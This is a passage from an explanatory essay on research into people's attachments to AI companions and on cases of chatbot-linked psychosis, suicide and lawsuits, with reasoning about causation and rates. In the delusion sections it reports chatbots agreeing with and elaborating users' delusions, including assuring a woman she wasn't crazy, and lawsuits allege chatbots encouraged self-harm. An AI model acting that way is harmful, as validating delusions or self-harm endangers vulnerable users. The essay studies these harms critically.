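*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* examined 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17, though nobody verified their ages. Software grouped quotations from the posts into topics, which two researchers then interpreted. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, whereas practising romantic conversations with an AI gave another user the courage to confess to a crush.

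Some of the posts describe effects that would be hard to anticipate. One user sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Another had a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable. These posts don't show how common such experiences are, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, and told the model to prioritise quotations about those topics.

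Some adults feel guilty towards chatbots too. De Ruiter interviewed her 11 Replika and ChatGPT users twice, three to eight weeks apart. She found most of them through social media. She used interpretative phenomenological analysis, a close reading of a few people's accounts to understand how they make sense of an experience. Lisa, a student who regards ChatGPT as a friend, felt guilty about ordering it to summarise an article. She also felt bad about not thanking it, though thanking it would have used up one of her limited free messages. John felt guilty for falling asleep before he had told his companion about his day.

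People were less consistent about blame. Sabrina excused her AI partner's forgetfulness because she understood how its memory worked, but she didn't excuse her husband's. Chloe's companion once wrote something that hurt her. She could have pressed a button to get a different reply, but she asked it whether it really saw her that way. She told de Ruiter that she would never be able to press the button, because she felt she was speaking with someone.

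### When words and conduct differ

Unlike Chloe, some people say one thing about AI and do another. For *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025) held three workshops with 22 qualitative researchers, who analyse material such as interviews. They recruited participants through posters, mailing lists and social media. Each participant used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise fictional interviews and propose research questions. The team then compared participants' chat logs with what they said about AI in a survey and a group discussion.

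Gulay and colleagues use the term "relational dissonance" for the gap between how people describe an AI and how they relate to it. People mostly don't notice this gap, and it needn't feel like a conflict. One participant compared AI to a car they were driving and called it "just a glorified chatbot", yet wrote "Excellent work!" to Claude. Another described writing prompts as a skill like riding a bike, but asked the AI, "What if I took a constructivist approach?", as one might ask a colleague.

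The chat logs show the gap exists, but not that these participants regarded the AI as a partner. "Excellent work!" may be a habit, or a practical way to tell the AI to carry on in the same style. The researchers also see dissonance in a participant who compared AI to a calculator but gave it strict instructions, which they say a more predictable tool wouldn't need. If both praise and strictness count as treating AI as more than a tool, it's hard to see what would count as treating it as just a tool.

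*She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ChatGPT and Replika users who formed deep attachments to chatbots while denying that the chatbots were persons. This raises the question of whether researchers should identify a relationship by what people say or by what they do.

What people do should probably count for more than what they say, provided the conduct continues over time and concerns one particular AI. What people say depends partly on who is listening. The users Skjuve studied reported a sense of stigma, which gives people a reason to understate a bond, while members of a forum that celebrates AI weddings have a reason to exaggerate it. The woman who renamed her boyfriend to placate her companion was in a relationship with it by Kelley's standard, whatever she would have called it. A few compliments during a workshop aren't a relationship,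 because they aren't part of a continuing association.

But behavior alone can't show whether someone who sends affectionate messages every night sees them as part of a game or a marriage, so researchers still have to ask. Kirk and colleagues, who give priority to the user's perception, could add that perception often shows in behavior, as it did when Chloe didn't press the button.

### Delusions and deaths

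The most serious accounts concern people who became delusional or died. In a 2025 case report, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and his colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis or mania. Her chat records show the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her she wasn't crazy. She recovered after hospital treatment with antipsychotic medication, but her psychosis returned three months later.

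Clinicians usually propose a feedback loop as the mechanism. Someone mentions a strange suspicion, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the person takes this as confirmation and goes further in the next message. Long sessions can also keep people from sleeping, and lack of sleep can itself make psychosis more likely. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that a chatbot's realism might add to the problem, because the chatbot feels like a person even to someone who knows it isn't one.

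Parts of this loop are well documented. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude agreed with users' suspicions and the users built on its agreement. But nobody has shown how often the loop leads to psychosis, and researchers can't ethically try to cause psychosis in an experiment.

Lawsuits contain stronger claims, but a complaint gives only one side's account. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. On 16 October 2026, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

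Chat records can show what each side wrote and when. After a 14-year-old boy in Florida died, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.ai. Wang and colleagues report that the boy's last messages to one of its characters were part of an affectionate exchange. But the record of that exchange cannot show what he would have done that day without the character.

In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. At that stage, a court assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so the judge didn't decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court records on an app company's website, Moen (2026) reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October 2026. Character.AI had settled cases, which the courts dismissed that month. A settlement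 doesn't establish what caused a death, because a company may pay to avoid a trial even if it expects to win. Florida and other states had also sued OpenAI.

### How to judge influence in one case

Doctors face a similar problem when they suspect a medicine has caused a side effect in one patient. They ask whether the symptom began after the patient started the medicine, eased when the patient stopped, and came back when the patient started again, and whether anything else could explain it.

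The evidence is mixed for the woman in Pierre's report. Her delusion developed while she was using the chatbot heavily, which is consistent with the chatbot having contributed. But she was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis. Her recovery doesn't show that the chatbot caused the delusion, because she was taking antipsychotics by then. Her relapse doesn't show this either, because although she was still using chatbots heavily, she had also stopped the antipsychotics and restarted the stimulants.

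Unlike the timing, her chat records show that the chatbot supported the particular belief she held, so it very probably strengthened that belief. Whether it made her psychotic is much less certain, because she might have become ill anyway and had a different delusion. The evidence for influence can therefore be strong for one outcome and weak for another in the same person.

Prior vulnerability does not rule out AI influence. Bipolar disorder makes it more likely that the man suing OpenAI would have become delusional without ChatGPT, but it may also have made him easier to influence. If so, ChatGPT was still a cause of his delusions, just as a peanut is a cause of death when it kills someone with an allergy.

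North Carolina parents suing Google over its chatbot Gemini describe their 13-year-old daughter as "once-healthy", according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. If true, this makes an existing illness a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out an illness that nobody had noticed or that began at about the same time.

Whether the outcome would have happened anyway also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. A doctor may want to know how the patient would have been with no chatbot. Someone who complains about missing safeguards is comparing the chatbot with a safer version of itself. Suppose a man would have become equally delusional without ChatGPT, but a version with better safeguards would have persuaded him to call his doctor. ChatGPT didn't make him worse than he would have been without it, but the missing safeguards made a difference.

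### From single cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to show that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but even hundreds of cases wouldn't show how often this happens or whether chatbots make psychosis more common.

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 25 in every 100,000 of them would develop psychosis for the first time each year without it. Then 25,000 users a year would become psychotic even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's risk. Many of them would probably discuss their delusions with it, and some would leave alarming chat records. Journalists and lawyers could therefore find many disturbing cases whether or not the chatbot raised the risk.

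Now suppose the chatbot raises the rate to 30 in 100,000. That would be 5,000 extra cases a year, which is a serious harm, but most people who became psychotic while using it would have done so anyway:

share of cases due to the AI = (rate with it − rate without it) ÷ rate with it = (30 − 25) ÷ 30 = 1/6

If we knew nothing else about a user who became psychotic, there would be a one-in-six chance that they would have stayed well without the chatbot. Details such as chat records and earlier illness could raise or lower that figure. The calculation assumes that the chatbot never prevents psychosis. If it prevented some cases, it must have caused more than 5,000 to produce the same net increase.

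Nobody knows how often AI companions help or harm people. Court cases can't show this, because people go to court when something has gone wrong, and people whose companions helped them have no reason to sue. Some members of the online community "My Boyfriend is AI" credit their companions with saving their lives. Their claims are as hard to check as the allegations in the lawsuits, because both depend on what would have happened without the companion.
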